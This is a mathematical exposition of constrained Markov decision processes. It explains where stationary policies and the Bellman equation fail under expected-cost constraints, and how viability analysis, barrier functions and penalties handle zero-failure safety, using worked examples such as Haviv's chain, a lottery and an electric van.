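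Learning algorithms for these problems usually search for a stationary policy, and their losses are measured against the best stationary policy. Such a policy may not exist, so Yu, Bae and Lee (2026) have to assume that it does in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*.

### One-way doors

Yu, Baek and Lee leave open how much of this holds for multichain problems. Their proof needs a stationary policy under which all the long-run states form one recurrent class, and such a policy may not exist. The relative interior and the extreme points of $X$ may then be unattainable, so it is unclear whether the best Lagrangian bound still equals the stationary value.

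An example from Brázdil and colleagues shows that stationary policies can fall short of the optimal safe value by a fixed amount. It is essentially the two-state problem, except that the agent can move from state 1 to state 2 but not back. A stationary policy either never leaves state 1, which is unsafe, or leaves with positive probability at each step and eventually reaches state 2, where its average reward is 0. The stationary value is therefore 0, while flipping a coin at the start still gives $\tfrac12$. The best Lagrangian bound is also $\tfrac12$, so the bound doesn't always equal the stationary value. The example also refuted an earlier published claim that stationary randomised policies always come arbitrarily close to the best achievable averages.

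The agent should leave state 1 with total probability $\tfrac12$, but a stationary policy with any chance of leaving a state eventually leaves it with probability one. *Unifying Two Views on Multiple Mean-Payoff Objectives in Markov Decision Processes* (2015) gives a similar example, in which the agent must remain in one part of the problem with probability between 0.1 and $\tfrac23$.

In a multichain problem, the linear program over $X$ can also overestimate what policies can achieve, even policies with memory. Mannor and Tsitsiklis give the example of two unconnected states. The polytope $X$ contains every way of dividing the time between the two, but an agent that starts in one stays there.

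To correct this, Brázdil and colleagues use a larger linear program that accounts for where the agent starts. Besides the long-run frequencies, it has variables for how often the agent takes each action before it settles, and for the probability that it settles in each state. States are grouped into maximal end components, the largest sets within which the agent can keep travelling between all states forever. For each component, the probability of settling there must equal the total long-run frequency of its actions. In the one-way problem, the program maximises the probability $y$ of settling in state 1, subject to $1-y \ge \tfrac12$, so its value is $\tfrac12$.

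Every solution of this larger program corresponds to a policy with two modes. The agent travels in the first mode, then switches permanently at a random time to the second, where it follows a fixed stationary policy. One bit of memory is enough to record the mode. Every finite problem with limits on expected average costs therefore has an optimal safe policy if it has any safe policy, regardless of its structure or number of constraints. The method also finds such a policy in polynomial time.

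### Policies that switch once

Work on constrained averages began with unichain problems, for which Cyrus Derman showed that stationary policies are enough. Derman and Veinott (1972), in *Constrained Markov Decision Chains*, gave the first algorithm without the unichain restriction. Kallenberg recounts that an optimal Markov policy still exists in multichain problems. *Constrained Undiscounted Stochastic Dynamic Programming* gives an algorithm for computing one and conditions under which a stationary policy is optimal. However, the general construction requires a lot of computation, and Atia and colleagues point out that the resulting policy may use a different rule at every step.

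Krass and Vrieze (2002), in *Achieving target state-action frequencies in multichain average-reward Markov decision processes*, found a much simpler form. For any feasible target frequencies, they construct two stationary policies and a random time at which the agent switches permanently from the first to the second. The construction is easy to compute. In the one-way problem, the first policy always moves to state 2 and the second always stays. Before each step, the agent switches with probability $\tfrac12$ in state 1 and probability 1 in state 2, so it settles in each state with probability $\tfrac12$.

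The agent needs to record whether it has already changed over. Krass and Vrieze show that adding suitable states and actions to the MDP makes a stationary policy sufficient. For the one-way problem, splitting state 1 into "undecided" and "decided" is enough. Atia and colleagues object that the resulting policy still isn't stationary in the original problem, that the lottery may put no fixed limit on when the change happens, and that the method needs exact target frequencies instead of upper and lower bounds.

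Their own approach allows only certain classes of stationary policies. One class contains the policies that use every available action in the terminal components, the parts of the problem that the agent cannot leave once it enters them. This fixes the recurrent classes in advance, so the frequencies in the linear program match those of the policy. In the original two-state problem, with the door open both ways, these are the policies with $\alpha$ and $\beta$ strictly between 0 and 1. They get arbitrarily close to $\tfrac12$ but still cannot reach it.

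In one test problem, an agent starts on a large frozen island and can move to either of two smaller ones, but cannot return. The constraints require it to spend at least 25% of its time among the logs on each small island. Because the agent ends up on only one island, a policy can satisfy both constraints only on average, by going to each small island with a suitable probability.

### Infinitely many states

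With infinitely many states, there may be no optimal stationary deterministic policy, even without constraints. *On the existence of optimal stationary policies for average Markov decision processes* (Xia, Guo and Cao, 2020) discusses an example from Martin Puterman's textbook on MDPs. The states are $1, 2, 3, \dots$ and the agent starts in state 1. In state $i$ it can advance to $i+1$ for no reward, or stay for a reward of $1 - \tfrac1i$.

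A stationary deterministic policy either advances forever, with average reward 0, or stops at some state $i$, with average reward $1 - \tfrac1i$. The supremum is 1, and none of these policies attains it. A history-dependent policy does, by staying $i$ times in each state $i$ and then advancing. By the time it leaves state $n$, it has taken $n(n+3)/2$ steps and earned $n(n-1)/2$, so its average is

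$$\frac{n-1}{n+3},$$

which is 0.69 for $n = 10$, 0.96 for $n = 100$ and tends to 1.

Randomisation can replace memory here. A stationary policy that advances from state $i$ with probability $1/(i+1)$ also stays $i$ times on average before advancing. The fraction of steps it spends advancing tends to zero, and its average reward is also 1.

The compactness argument fails here because the average reward isn't upper semicontinuous. A policy that advances through the first thousand states and then stops earns more than 0.999, but as the stopping point moves further out, these policies converge to one that advances forever and earns nothing. If staying in state $i$ instead had a cost of $\tfrac1i$ and advancing were free, the average cost would be continuous. Xia and colleagues use this continuity to prove that a stationary optimal policy exists, which in this example is to advance forever.

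A small change to the example leaves no optimal policy of any kind. Suppose that once the agent has stayed in a state, it can never advance again. Every trajectory then has an average reward below 1, so every policy does too, although the supremum is still 1.

Existence theorems for infinite state spaces therefore need further conditions, and some theorems also optimize over the starting distribution. Yu (2019), in *On Linear Programming for Constrained and Unconstrained Average-Cost Markov Decision Processes*, assumes countably many actions, costs that grow without bound outside compact sets, and a condition on the transition probabilities. Under these assumptions, some stationary policy and starting distribution are jointly optimal, and the distribution stays the same from step to step under the policy. In the original two-state problem, one such pair has the agent start in each state with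 probability $\tfrac12$ and always stay where it is, which gives an expected average reward and utility of $\tfrac12$ each.

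## Why does the ordinary Bellman equation fail under an expected-cost constraint?

The Bellman equation finds the best action in each state separately. This works without constraints because the agent's choice in one state doesn't limit its choices in another. An expected-cost constraint averages over all trajectories, so all the states the agent might reach share one budget. The best action in a state can then depend on what the agent would have done in a state it never reached.

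### Why the equation holds without constraints

The first section gave the Bellman equation for the unconstrained optimal value $v^*$:

$$v^*(s) = \max_a \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v^*(s') \Big\}.$$

The left side can't be larger than the right. After any policy takes action $a$ in state $s$ and the agent moves to $s'$, the rest of the policy is a policy started from $s'$, so it returns at most $v^*(s')$.

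To show that the left side can't be smaller, we choose for each state $s'$ a policy that returns at least $v^*(s') - \varepsilon$. An agent that takes a maximising action in $s$ and then follows the policy chosen for the state where it lands gets a return within $\gamma\varepsilon$ of the right side, and $\varepsilon$ can be as small as we like. This step combines policies that we chose separately for each next state.

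Splicing also proves Bellman's principle of optimality, which is that the rest of an optimal plan is itself optimal. Suppose an optimal policy is in state $y$ at time $t$ with probability $q > 0$, and its continuation there returns $\delta$ less than some other policy started from $y$. Switching to the other policy then would raise the total return by $\gamma^t q\,\delta$, which contradicts the original policy's optimality.

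The ordinary Bellman equation also gives a single policy that is optimal from every state. If $\pi$ picks a maximising action in each state, then $v^\pi$ and $v^*$ satisfy the same linear equation. That equation has only one solution because $\gamma < 1$, so $v^\pi = v^*$.

The return from a random start is the average of the returns from the possible starting states, and $\pi$ maximises every one of these returns. The starting distribution therefore affects the optimal value but not the choice of policy. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues (2010), in *Dynamic consistency for Stochastic Optimal Control problems*, point out that this property is special and disappears when the problem includes a constraint on an expectation.

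### The step that breaks

Let $V_d(s)$ be the optimal safe value from state $s$ with budget $d$. The obvious way to adapt the Bellman equation is to write $V_d$ in place of $v^*$ on both sides. For the one-state example with a budget of 5, this gives

$$V = \max\{1 + 0.9\,V,\ 0.9\,V\}.$$

The true value is 5, but substituting $V = 5$ into the right-hand side gives 5.5. The only solution is $V = 10$, the value without any constraint. The equation resets the agent's budget to 5 after every step, so the cost of going fast never reduces the budget for later steps.

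The general problem is easiest to see by writing out the constraint at some time $t$. Let $q(s')$ be the probability that the agent is in state $s'$ at that time, and $C(s')$ its expected discounted cost from then on. The policy is safe if

$$\text{expected cost before } t \;+\; \gamma^t \sum_{s'} q(s')\, C(s') \;\le\; d.$$

The constraint limits only the weighted sum of costs across states. A safe policy can have $C(s') > d$ in one state if its cost is lower in others, so its return from $s'$ may be higher than $V_d(s')$. The argument that the left side of the equation can't be larger than the right side therefore fails.

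Splicing also fails, because a better continuation at $y$ may raise $C(y)$ and push the sum over $d$, even if that continuation would be safe for an agent that started at $y$. If the agent is using the whole budget, raising $C(y)$ by 1 means lowering $C(z)$ at another state $z$ by $q(y)/q(z)$, so we can no longer choose the continuations separately.

### Haviv's example

Haviv gave a well-known example of this failure in *On constrained Markov decision processes* (1996). It uses long-run averages and limits the agent to spending at most 12.5% of its time, averaged over trajectories, in certain bad states.

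The agent starts in state $x$. With probability $\tfrac12$ it moves to chain 1, a group of states that it can never leave, where it earns nothing and spends 20% of its time in bad states. Otherwise it moves to state $y$, where it makes its only decision. Action $a$ leads to chain 2, where the agent earns \$10 per step and spends at most 5% of its time in bad states. Action $b$ leads to chain 3, where it earns \$20 per step and spends 10% of its time in bad states.

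| Start | Action at $y$ | Average reward | Bad-state frequency | Safe? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x$ | $a$ | \$5 | at most 0.125 | Yes |
| $x$ | $b$ | \$10 | $\tfrac12(0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15$ | No |
| $y$ | $a$ | \$10 | at most 0.05 | Yes |
| $y$ | $b$ | \$20 | 0.1 | Yes |

An agent that starts at $x$ must plan to take action $a$, while an agent that starts at $y$ should take $b$ and earn twice as much. The rest of the optimal plan from $x$ is therefore not optimal from $y$, and no single policy is optimal from both states. Randomising doesn't remove the conflict, because even if chain 2 had no bad states, an agent starting at $x$ could choose $b$ with probability at most $\tfrac12$.

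A recursion that applied the 0.125 cap separately in every state would also give the wrong value for $x$. Chain 1 breaks the cap on its own, so its value would be $-\infty$, and so would the value of $x$. The true value of $x$ is \$5, because the agent can offset the time in chain 1 by being careful at $y$.

### A different cap at each later state

Chong, Miller and Adaska (2011), in *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints*, reply that the plan from $x$ is still optimal at $y$, but for a problem with a different cap. Suppose the optimal plan reaches $y$ at time $t$ with probability $q$, and its average cost from the other states it might be in at that time is $K$. Then the cap at $y$ is the number $d_y$ that satisfies

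$$q\,d_y + (1-q)\,K = d, \qquad\text{so}\qquad d_y = \frac{d - (1-q)K}{q}.$$

In Haviv's example, $d = 0.125$, $q = \tfrac12$ and $K = 0.2$, so $d_y = 0.05$. Chong and colleagues describe the difference between $d$ and $d_y$, 0.075, as the part of the constraint that the agent has "spent" on the way from $x$ to $y$. With the cap at $d_y = 0.05$, action $b$ is unsafe at $y$ and $a$ is optimal.

A splicing argument shows why this works when the long-run averages converge. Suppose some policy from $y$ had a cost of at most $d_y$ and a higher reward than the optimal plan has from there. The agent could follow the optimal plan and switch to this policy on reaching $y$ at time $t$. Because $d_y$ already accounts for the cost of the other branches, the combined policy would have an overall cost of at most $q\,d_y + (1-q)K = d$. It would therefore be safe from $x$ and have a higher reward than the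 optimal plan, which is a contradiction.

The theorem of Chong and colleagues has stronger assumptions, including a Bellman equation in which a Lagrange multiplier on cost replaces the constraint. Haviv's example doesn't meet them, because the multiplier would have to be negative. The splicing argument doesn't depend on a multiplier, so the cap of 0.05 is still correct.

The new cap restores the principle of optimality but doesn't give a recursion over states, because $d_y$ depends on information that the state $y$ doesn't contain: where the agent started, how likely it was to reach $y$, and the cost its plan would have incurred in the other branches.

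### An unlikely branch can escape the constraint

The cap at a later state can also be much looser than the original. In an example from Chong and colleagues, a person who wins a lottery decides whether to squander the money, and one who doesn't win decides whether to buy a yacht they can't afford. The overall risk of going broke must be at most 0.3.

Chow and Pavone (2015), in *A Time Consistent Formulation of Risk Constrained Stochastic Optimal Control*, give a version with a 0.1 chance of winning. After a win, squandering gives a satisfaction of 50 and certain bankruptcy, while saving gives 30 and a risk of 0.05. After a loss, the yacht gives 20 and a risk of 0.4, and going without gives 10 and a risk of 0.2. There are four deterministic plans:

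| After a win | After a loss | Expected satisfaction | Overall risk of going broke |
|---|---|---|---|
| Save | No yacht | 12 | 0.185 |
| Squander | No yacht | 14 | 0.28 |
| Save | Yacht | 21 | 0.365 |
| Squander | Yacht | 23 | 0.46 |

The best safe plan is to squander the winnings and go broke for certain. (Chow and Pavone report 12 as the optimum, but the plan worth 14 also satisfies their constraint.) The formula caps the winner's probability of going broke at $(0.3 - 0.9 \times 0.2)/0.1 = 1.2$, which is no restriction, since a probability can't exceed 1. With these numbers, squandering fits within the overall limit whenever the chance of winning is at most $\tfrac18$, because the risk in a less likely branch counts less towards the average.

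This result depends on ruling out randomised plans. If the person may randomise, the spare risk is better used on the yacht, which adds more satisfaction per unit of risk than squandering does. The best plan is then to save after a win and buy the yacht with probability 0.64 after a loss, which gives an expected satisfaction of 17.75. The cap after a win therefore falls from 1.2 to 0.05, purely because of a change in what the person would have done after losing.

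### Is the equation or the constraint at fault?

Chong and colleagues report Haviv as arguing that an agent at $y$ should obviously choose $b$, so a constraint that rules it out must be flawed. They answer that the principle of optimality never required the later problem to have the same constraint as the original one. They also concede that their theorem may not satisfy Haviv, since one can object to a limit that depends on the past.

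The disagreement arises partly because the principle doesn't specify which criterion of optimality applies at each later stage. Shapiro and Pichler (2016) call it "rather vague" for this reason in *Time and Dynamic Consistency of Risk Averse Stochastic Programs*. Haviv keeps the cap at 0.125, while Chong and colleagues lower it to 0.05, so they judge the same action by different criteria.

The right criterion depends on the purpose of the constraint. Suppose a company runs 1,000 machines that all follow Haviv's example, and a regulator limits the fleet's average time in bad states to 12.5%. About 500 machines end up in chain 1, and if the rest choose $b$, the fleet's average is 15%. Because other machines are in the branch that a given machine avoided, it makes sense for the machines at $y$ to compensate. If the constraint is meant to protect the owner of a single machine, it makes little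 sense to restrict that machine because of a failure that didn't happen to it. Similarly, in the lottery example, a low average rate of bankruptcy may satisfy a lender with many customers, but it doesn't protect the winner.

Chong and colleagues suggest fixing this by constraining only what the agent's decisions can affect. Nothing the agent does at $y$ changes whether it enters chain 1, so they would apply the cap only to chains 2 and 3. Action $b$ is then optimal from both $x$ and $y$. But the overall frequency of bad states is now 0.15, so this fix doesn't help if the original limit must hold.

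### Haviv's remedy

Haviv proposes a sample-path constraint instead, which requires the long-run frequency of bad states to be at most 0.125 with probability one, not just on average. A policy is then safe from $x$ if and only if it is safe from every state it can reach. The agent can't make up for high costs on one trajectory with low costs on another, so changing the continuation at $y$ doesn't affect what is safe elsewhere, and splicing works again.

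In the lottery example this gives sensible answers. The winner can't squander the money, because that leads to a bad-state frequency of 1, and the loser can't buy the yacht, because that leads to a frequency of 0.4, which is also above the limit. Chong and colleagues add a variant in which both the winner and the loser may buy a yacht. The winner can buy one without breaking the limit and should, but the loser should not.

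In Haviv's own example, however, the remedy leaves no safe policy. The agent enters chain 1 with probability $\tfrac12$ whatever it does, and the frequency there is 0.2, so the optimal safe value from $x$ falls from \$5 to $-\infty$. According to Chong and colleagues, Haviv noticed this but didn't offer a solution.

*Markov Decision Processes with Sample Path Constraints* had already compared the two kinds of constraint for long-run averages. They are equivalent for certain classes of problem, but in many others the safe policies and the optimal ones differ. As the last section explained, requiring the average cost to stay within budget on almost every trajectory doesn't lower the value if the agent can always travel back and forth between the relevant states. In Haviv's example, some transitions can't be reversed, and the stricter constraint can lower the value a great deal.

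When a limit on discounted cost applies to every trajectory, the agent no longer has to consider branches it didn't take, but its remaining budget still depends on the cost it has already incurred. In the one-state example with an almost-sure limit of 5, an agent that has gone fast six times has to slow down, even though its state hasn't changed.

### No policy is optimal for every starting distribution

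In Haviv's example, the best action at $y$ depends on whether the agent started there. The two-state example from the first section shows that the Bellman equation can also fail when one policy is optimal from every state. Staying in L gives reward 0 and safety score 0, moving to R gives reward 1 and safety score $-1$, and each step in R gives reward 1 and safety score 1. The expected safety score must be at least 0.

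The earlier version had $\gamma = 0$. Ding, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, also solve it for $\gamma = \tfrac14$, so that the future counts. If the agent stays in L with probability $p$ at each step, its values from L are

$$V_{\text{reward}}(L) = \frac{1-p}{1-\gamma p}\cdot\frac{1}{1-\gamma}, \qquad V_{\text{safety}}(L) = \frac{1-p}{1-\gamma p}\cdot\frac{2\gamma - 1}{1-\gamma}.$$

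From R, both values are $1/(1-\gamma) = \tfrac43$. If the agent starts in L with probability $\rho$, the constraint requires $p \ge 2(3\rho-2)/(3\rho-1)$ when $\rho \ge \tfrac23$. Staying less often earns more, so the best $p$ is the smallest one that is safe:

| Chance of starting in L | Best chance of staying in L | Optimal safe value |
|---|---|---|
| $2/3$ | 0 | 1.33 |
| $7/9$ | 0.5 | 0.89 |
| 0.9 | 0.82 | 0.40 |
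| 1 | 1 | 0 |

Always staying in L is optimal for an agent that starts in L, because any chance of moving makes its expected safety score negative. The same policy is optimal for an agent that starts in R, which has no real choice. Without a constraint, a policy that is optimal from each state would also be optimal for any mixture of starting states. Here, when $\rho = \tfrac79$, always staying returns only 0.30, a third of the optimal safe value.

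The conflict disappears if $\gamma \ge \tfrac12$. The later safety scores in R then make up for the initial loss, so moving immediately is safe and optimal from every start.

The lack of a common optimal policy also affects learning algorithms. Some methods for two-player games on MDPs solve a small game in each state and rely on one solution being optimal in every state. A constrained problem can be written as a game between the agent and an opponent who sets the penalty for violating the constraint, but Ding and colleagues explain that these methods don't apply to it. They instead analyse how far the whole policy is from an optimal one for a fixed starting distribution.

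### Time consistency

Economists and researchers in multistage decision theory call this kind of failure time inconsistency. A plan is time consistent if an agent that solves the problem again partway through, starting from its current situation, has no reason to change the plan. *Time Consistency for Multistage Stochastic Optimization Problems under Constraints in Expectation* (Carpentier, Chancelier and De Lara, 2022) gives a precise definition, which requires the rest of the plan, at each time, to be optimal for every possible value of the current state. This definition combines Bellman's principle with the existence of one policy that is optimal from every state. Any plan that comes from the unconstrained Bellman equation satisfies it.

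With an expected-cost constraint, replanning can be unsafe. In Haviv's example, an agent that solves the problem again at $y$ with the original cap switches to $b$, which brings the overall frequency to 0.15. Replanning does worse in the one-state example, where one optimal plan is the fixed timetable that begins with six fast steps. An agent that replans after every step with a fresh budget of 5 restarts this timetable each time, so it goes fast forever and incurs a cost of 10, twice the budget.

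The fair-coin policy in the same example, by contrast, remains optimal however often the agent replans, because its expected cost from any step onwards is 5. Two plans with the same return and expected cost can therefore differ in time consistency.

Time inconsistency also occurs in problems that involve variance. Bäuerle and Jaśkiewicz (2023) study it in *Time-consistency in the mean-variance problem* for investors who trade off the mean of their final wealth against its variance. Chow and Pavone give a small example with a limit on variance. The first stage costs 0 or 10 with equal probability. If the second stage always costs 10, the total is 10 or 20, with variance 25. If the agent instead chooses a second-stage cost of 20 whenever the first stage costs 0, the total is always 20, with variance 0. When the limit on the variance is below 25, only the plan that always costs 20 is safe. After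 a first-stage cost of 0, this plan makes the agent incur 10 more than necessary, although by then it would prefer the lower cost.

Shapiro (2008), in *On a time consistency concept in risk averse multi-stage stochastic programming*, uses a related definition, under which an optimal decision must not depend on scenarios the agent already knows can't happen. Haviv's plan fails this test because at $y$ the only reason to avoid $b$ is the time the agent would have spent in chain 1. Shapiro adds that people can still carry out a time-inconsistent plan. The optimal safe policy from $x$ exists and is easy to follow, as long as the agent doesn't change plans partway.

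A problem can have a recursion and still not be time consistent in Shapiro's sense. In one of his examples, an investor minimises the average of the worst few percent of losses. The investor can fix a loss threshold at the start and solve the rest backwards in time with a Bellman-type equation. But the best threshold depends on every scenario that was possible at the start, including those since ruled out, so later decisions do too.

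Time consistency also depends on what counts as the state. Carpentier, Chancelier and colleagues showed in 2010 that a Bellman equation holds again if the state is the probability distribution of the agent's position. In Haviv's example, after one step from $x$, the distribution puts weight $\tfrac12$ on each of chain 1 and $y$, and the best plan is $a$. If the agent starts at $y$, all the weight is on $y$, and the best plan is $b$. These are different states, so their best plans can differ without contradiction. The inconsistency arises when an agent sees that it is at $y$ and replaces the first distribution with the second.

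This equation is rarely practical. With 1,000 states, its value function takes 1,000 probabilities as input, and with a continuous state space it takes infinitely many numbers. The resulting plan also works for only one budget, so a new budget requires solving the problem again. The 2022 paper avoids both difficulties by making the constraint level part of the state, which adds only one number per constraint.

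## When is it enough to remove the unsafe actions?

If safety means never visiting a failure set $F$, the agent can enforce the constraint one state at a time. It deletes every action that could lead to a state from which no policy can rule out failure, then solves an ordinary MDP with the actions that remain. This works because every branch with positive probability must avoid failure on its own, whereas an expected-cost constraint with a positive budget lets branches share that budget.

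A policy is therefore safe here if the probability that it ever enters $F$ is zero. States and actions are finite except where stated.

### States that have not failed but are doomed

Forbidding only the actions that lead directly into $F$ isn't enough, because an allowed action can lead to a state from which failure is unavoidable. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (Miller, Zeitler and colleagues, 2023) shows this for systems that let an untrusted controller fly an aircraft and switch to a backup controller when necessary. In its example, the untrusted controller moves the system from its starting state to a second state, from which both controllers lead to failure. A rule that looks one step ahead allows the move, because the second state isn't itself a failure. A rule that looks ten steps ahead can still allow it, because the path from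 the second state to failure could be eleven steps long.

A state is viable if some policy starting there avoids $F$ forever with probability one. A state outside $F$ that isn't viable is doomed. If transitions are deterministic, an agent in a doomed state is certain to fail. If they are random, it may avoid failure, but every policy has a positive probability of failure.

Suppose an electric van has a battery that holds 4 units of charge, and each kilometre takes one step and one unit. The van delivers a parcel 2 km from the depot and recharges when it returns. It fails if its charge reaches zero away from the depot. The state $(x,b)$ means that the van is $x$ km from the depot with $b$ units left. At the depot the van can wait or leave, and elsewhere it can drive further out or back. At $(2,2)$ it can also try a shortcut, which returns it to the depot in one step with probability 0.99 but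 otherwise takes it to $(3,1)$. A van at $(3,1)$ still has charge, but it is doomed because driving another kilometre in either direction uses its last unit.

The following procedure finds the viable states:

1. Start with all states outside $F$ and all their actions.
2. Delete every action that has a positive probability of leading outside the current set of states.
3. Remove every state that has no actions left.
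4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until nothing changes.

| Round | Actions deleted | States removed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both actions at $(3,1)$; driving out at $(1,1)$ | $(3,1)$ |
| 2 | Driving out and the shortcut at $(2,2)$ | None |
| 3 | None | None |

The viable states are the depot, $(1,3)$, $(2,2)$ and $(1,1)$. The procedure depends only on which transitions are possible, not on how likely they are, so it would delete the shortcut even if the van got lost only once in a million attempts.

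Many runtime systems use a smaller set than this, consisting of the states from which one fixed backup controller stays safe. Miller and colleagues show that this restriction can eliminate all of the reward. In a variant of their example, the untrusted controller moves the system back and forth between two harmless states, and the agent earns 1 each time it uses that controller. The backup controller is safe from the first state but fails from the second, so an agent restricted to the smaller set never leaves the first state and earns nothing. Always using the untrusted controller is also safe, and gives a discounted return of 10 for $\gamma = 0.9$. The deletion procedure keeps both states because it lets the agent choose any remaining action at each later step.

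### Why the surviving actions give exactly the safe policies

Let $S_V$ be the set of states that remain after the procedure, and $A_V(s)$ the set of actions that remain in state $s$. A policy that starts in $S_V$ is safe if and only if it uses only the remaining actions, except perhaps after histories of probability zero.

For one direction, a surviving action leads back into $S_V$ with probability one, so an agent that uses only surviving actions never leaves $S_V$, which contains no failure states.

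For the other direction, suppose a policy takes a deleted action with positive probability. If the procedure deleted the action in round 1, the action leads into $F$ with positive probability, so the policy is unsafe. If the procedure deleted it in a later round $k$, the action leads with positive probability into $F$ or to a state that the procedure removed before round $k$. Every action in such a state was deleted before round $k$, so the policy must take one of them next. Repeating the argument shows that the agent enters $F$ within $k$ steps with positive probability, so the policy is unsafe in this case too.

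The proof covers randomised and history-dependent policies, so the restriction excludes no safe policy. It also shows that $S_V$ is exactly the set of viable states. If the procedure removes a state in round $k$, an agent in that state fails within $k$ steps with probability at least $b^k$, where $b$ is the smallest positive transition probability.

### The Bellman equation on the viable states

The constrained problem is now an ordinary MDP with states $S_V$ and actions $A_V(s)$, and its optimal value $v$ satisfies

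$$v(s) = \max_{a \in A_V(s)} \Big\{ r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s,a)\, v(s') \Big\}, \qquad s \in S_V.$$

Every $s'$ that can occur on the right-hand side is viable, so $v$ is defined wherever the equation uses it. The usual proof then applies without change and shows that a single stationary deterministic policy, which picks a maximising action in each state, attains the optimal safe value from every viable state. The earlier argument that avoidance constraints give a closed safe set already showed that some safe policy attains the supremum, but that policy might have needed memory or randomisation.

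The other difficulties of the last section also disappear. The same policy is optimal for every starting distribution on $S_V$, the value of a starting distribution is the average of the values of its states, and an agent that replans partway has no reason to change its plan. If the starting distribution gives positive probability to a doomed state, no policy is safe and the value is $-\infty$. The reduction to an ordinary MDP doesn't depend on discounting, so results about unconstrained long-run averages also carry over.

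Suppose the van earns 10 for delivering its parcel, which it does on the way from $(1,3)$ to $(2,2)$, and that $\gamma = 0.9$. A safe round trip takes four steps, with the payment on the second, so the value at the depot is

$$v(\text{depot}) = \frac{0.9 \times 10}{1 - 0.9^4} \approx 26.17.$$

Without the constraint, the van would take the shortcut, which saves a step on most trips and raises the value to about 32.34. But each trip would carry a 1% risk of failure, so the van would be certain to fail eventually.

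### A barrier function for zero tolerance

Castellano, Min and colleagues (2021), in *Learning to Act Safely with Limited Exposure and Almost Sure Certainty*, express the same idea as a second value function. Let $D_{t+1}$ be 1 if the step from time $t$ causes damage and 0 otherwise. With the convention $\log 0 = -\infty$, the barrier function of a policy $\pi$ is

$$B^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}^\pi\Big[\sum_{t=0}^\infty \log(1 - D_{t+1}) \,\Big|\, s_0 = s,\ a_0 = a\Big].$$

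This is 0 if damage has probability zero and $-\infty$ otherwise. The optimal barrier function $B^*(s,a)$ is the maximum over policies. It is 0 if some continuation is safe after taking $a$ in $s$, and $-\infty$ if none is. It has its own Bellman equation, which contains no rewards and no discount factor:

$$B^*(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\log(1 - D_{t+1}) + \max_{a'} B^*(s_{t+1},a') \,\Big|\, s_t = s,\ a_t = a\Big].$$

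Because there is no discounting, the equation has more than one solution. Setting $B = -\infty$ everywhere also satisfies it, although that would label every action unsafe. To get $B^*$, the agent has to start from 0 everywhere and apply the right-hand side repeatedly. Each application then assigns $-\infty$ to the same pairs that one round of the deletion procedure removes.

Castellano and colleagues also prove a separation principle. If the agent receives $-\infty$ for damage on top of its usual rewards, the value of any policy is its ordinary return plus its barrier function. For a safe policy the barrier term is 0. For an unsafe one it is $-\infty$, which no bounded return can offset. The agent can therefore learn what is safe without knowing the rewards, and reuse the result for a new task in the same environment. In the van example, the optimal barrier function and the best safe return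 after each action are:

| State | Action | $B^*$ | Best safe return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Leave | 0 | 26.17 |
| Depot | Wait | 0 | 23.55 |
| $(1,3)$ | Out | 0 | 29.08 |
| $(1,3)$ | Back | 0 | 23.55 |
| $(2,2)$ | Back | 0 | 21.20 |
| $(2,2)$ | Out or shortcut | $-\infty$ | $-\infty$ |
| $(1,1)$ | Back | 0 | 23.55 |
| $(1,1)$ | Out | $-\infty$ | $-\infty$ |
| $(3,1)$ | Out or back | $-\infty$ | $-\infty$ |

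Learning the barrier is easier than learning values, because a single observed failure proves that an action is unsafe, while estimating an average takes many samples. If the agent can sample any state-action pair it likes, Castellano and colleagues bound the expected number of samples needed to find every unsafe pair by

$$(L+1)\,\frac{|S||A|}{b}\,\log(|S||A|+1),$$

where $L$ is the longest delay before the damage from an unsafe action can show up. With 100 states, 4 actions, $b = 0.01$ and $L = 5$, this is about 1.4 million. The bound is loose, but it is finite, and the agent never labels a safe pair as unsafe. It does have to cause some damage while learning, since it has no other way to discover what is dangerous.

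The test used a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting the walls or an obstacle. With the barrier, the robot reached the goal in all 100 test runs at every stage of training. Ordinary Q-learning, which learns a value for each state-action pair, succeeded in 49 of 100 runs both after 20,000 episodes and after 50,000. The comparison somewhat favors the barrier method, because the robot had already trained for two million episodes to learn the barrier.

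Rao, Jayanth and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, learn safety and return together, using a graded safety margin in place of 0 and $-\infty$. In their setting, a state is viable if the agent can avoid failure from there however an adversary disturbs it. Their equation caps the task value at the safety value of the current policy, and it reduces to the ordinary Bellman equation where the caps have no effect. Each of the two value updates converges if the other is held fixed, but a small change in the task value can switch the policy and make the safety value jump. They therefore update the safety value on a faster timescale. In tests with neural networks, safety violations were close to zero.

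All of these methods assume that no damage is acceptable. If the agent may suffer some, the state must include how much more damage it may suffer, as the next section explains.

### When a finite penalty gives the same answer

Engineers often leave the unsafe actions in place and subtract a penalty for failure. An infinite penalty enforces the constraint, but it can require multiplying a zero probability by an infinite penalty, which is undefined. Castellano, Bazerque and Mallada (2020), in *Assured RL*, avoid this by treating the infinite penalty as the limit of ever larger finite ones. For any fixed unsafe policy, the value tends to $-\infty$ as the penalty grows. But an engineer has to choose the penalty before knowing which policy the agent will find, so a single penalty has to deter every unsafe policy.

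Suppose that failure ends the run and costs $p$, discounted to the time at which it happens. Let $\rho(\pi)$ be the expected value of $\gamma^T$, where $T$ is the time of failure, counting runs that never fail as 0. The penalised objective is $J_r(\pi) - p\,\rho(\pi)$. An unsafe policy scores less than the optimal safe value exactly when

$$p > \frac{J_r(\pi) - V_{\text{safe}}}{\rho(\pi)}.$$

The numerator is what the agent gains by being unsafe, and the denominator is its discounted chance of failure. A single finite penalty can deter the agent from every unsafe policy if and only if this ratio is bounded above across those policies.

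For example, let $\gamma = 0.9$ and suppose an agent can stay put, earning 1 per step, or dash, earning 15 at once but failing one step later and incurring a penalty $p$. Staying forever returns 10. Dashing at once returns $15 - 0.9p$, which is less than 10 if $p > 5/0.9 \approx 5.56$. The agent therefore dashes when the penalty is 5, for a return of 10.5, but stays when the penalty is 6, because dashing would return 9.6. Raising the penalty to 1,000 has no further effect, because an agent that stays never incurs it.

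### Safe value functions

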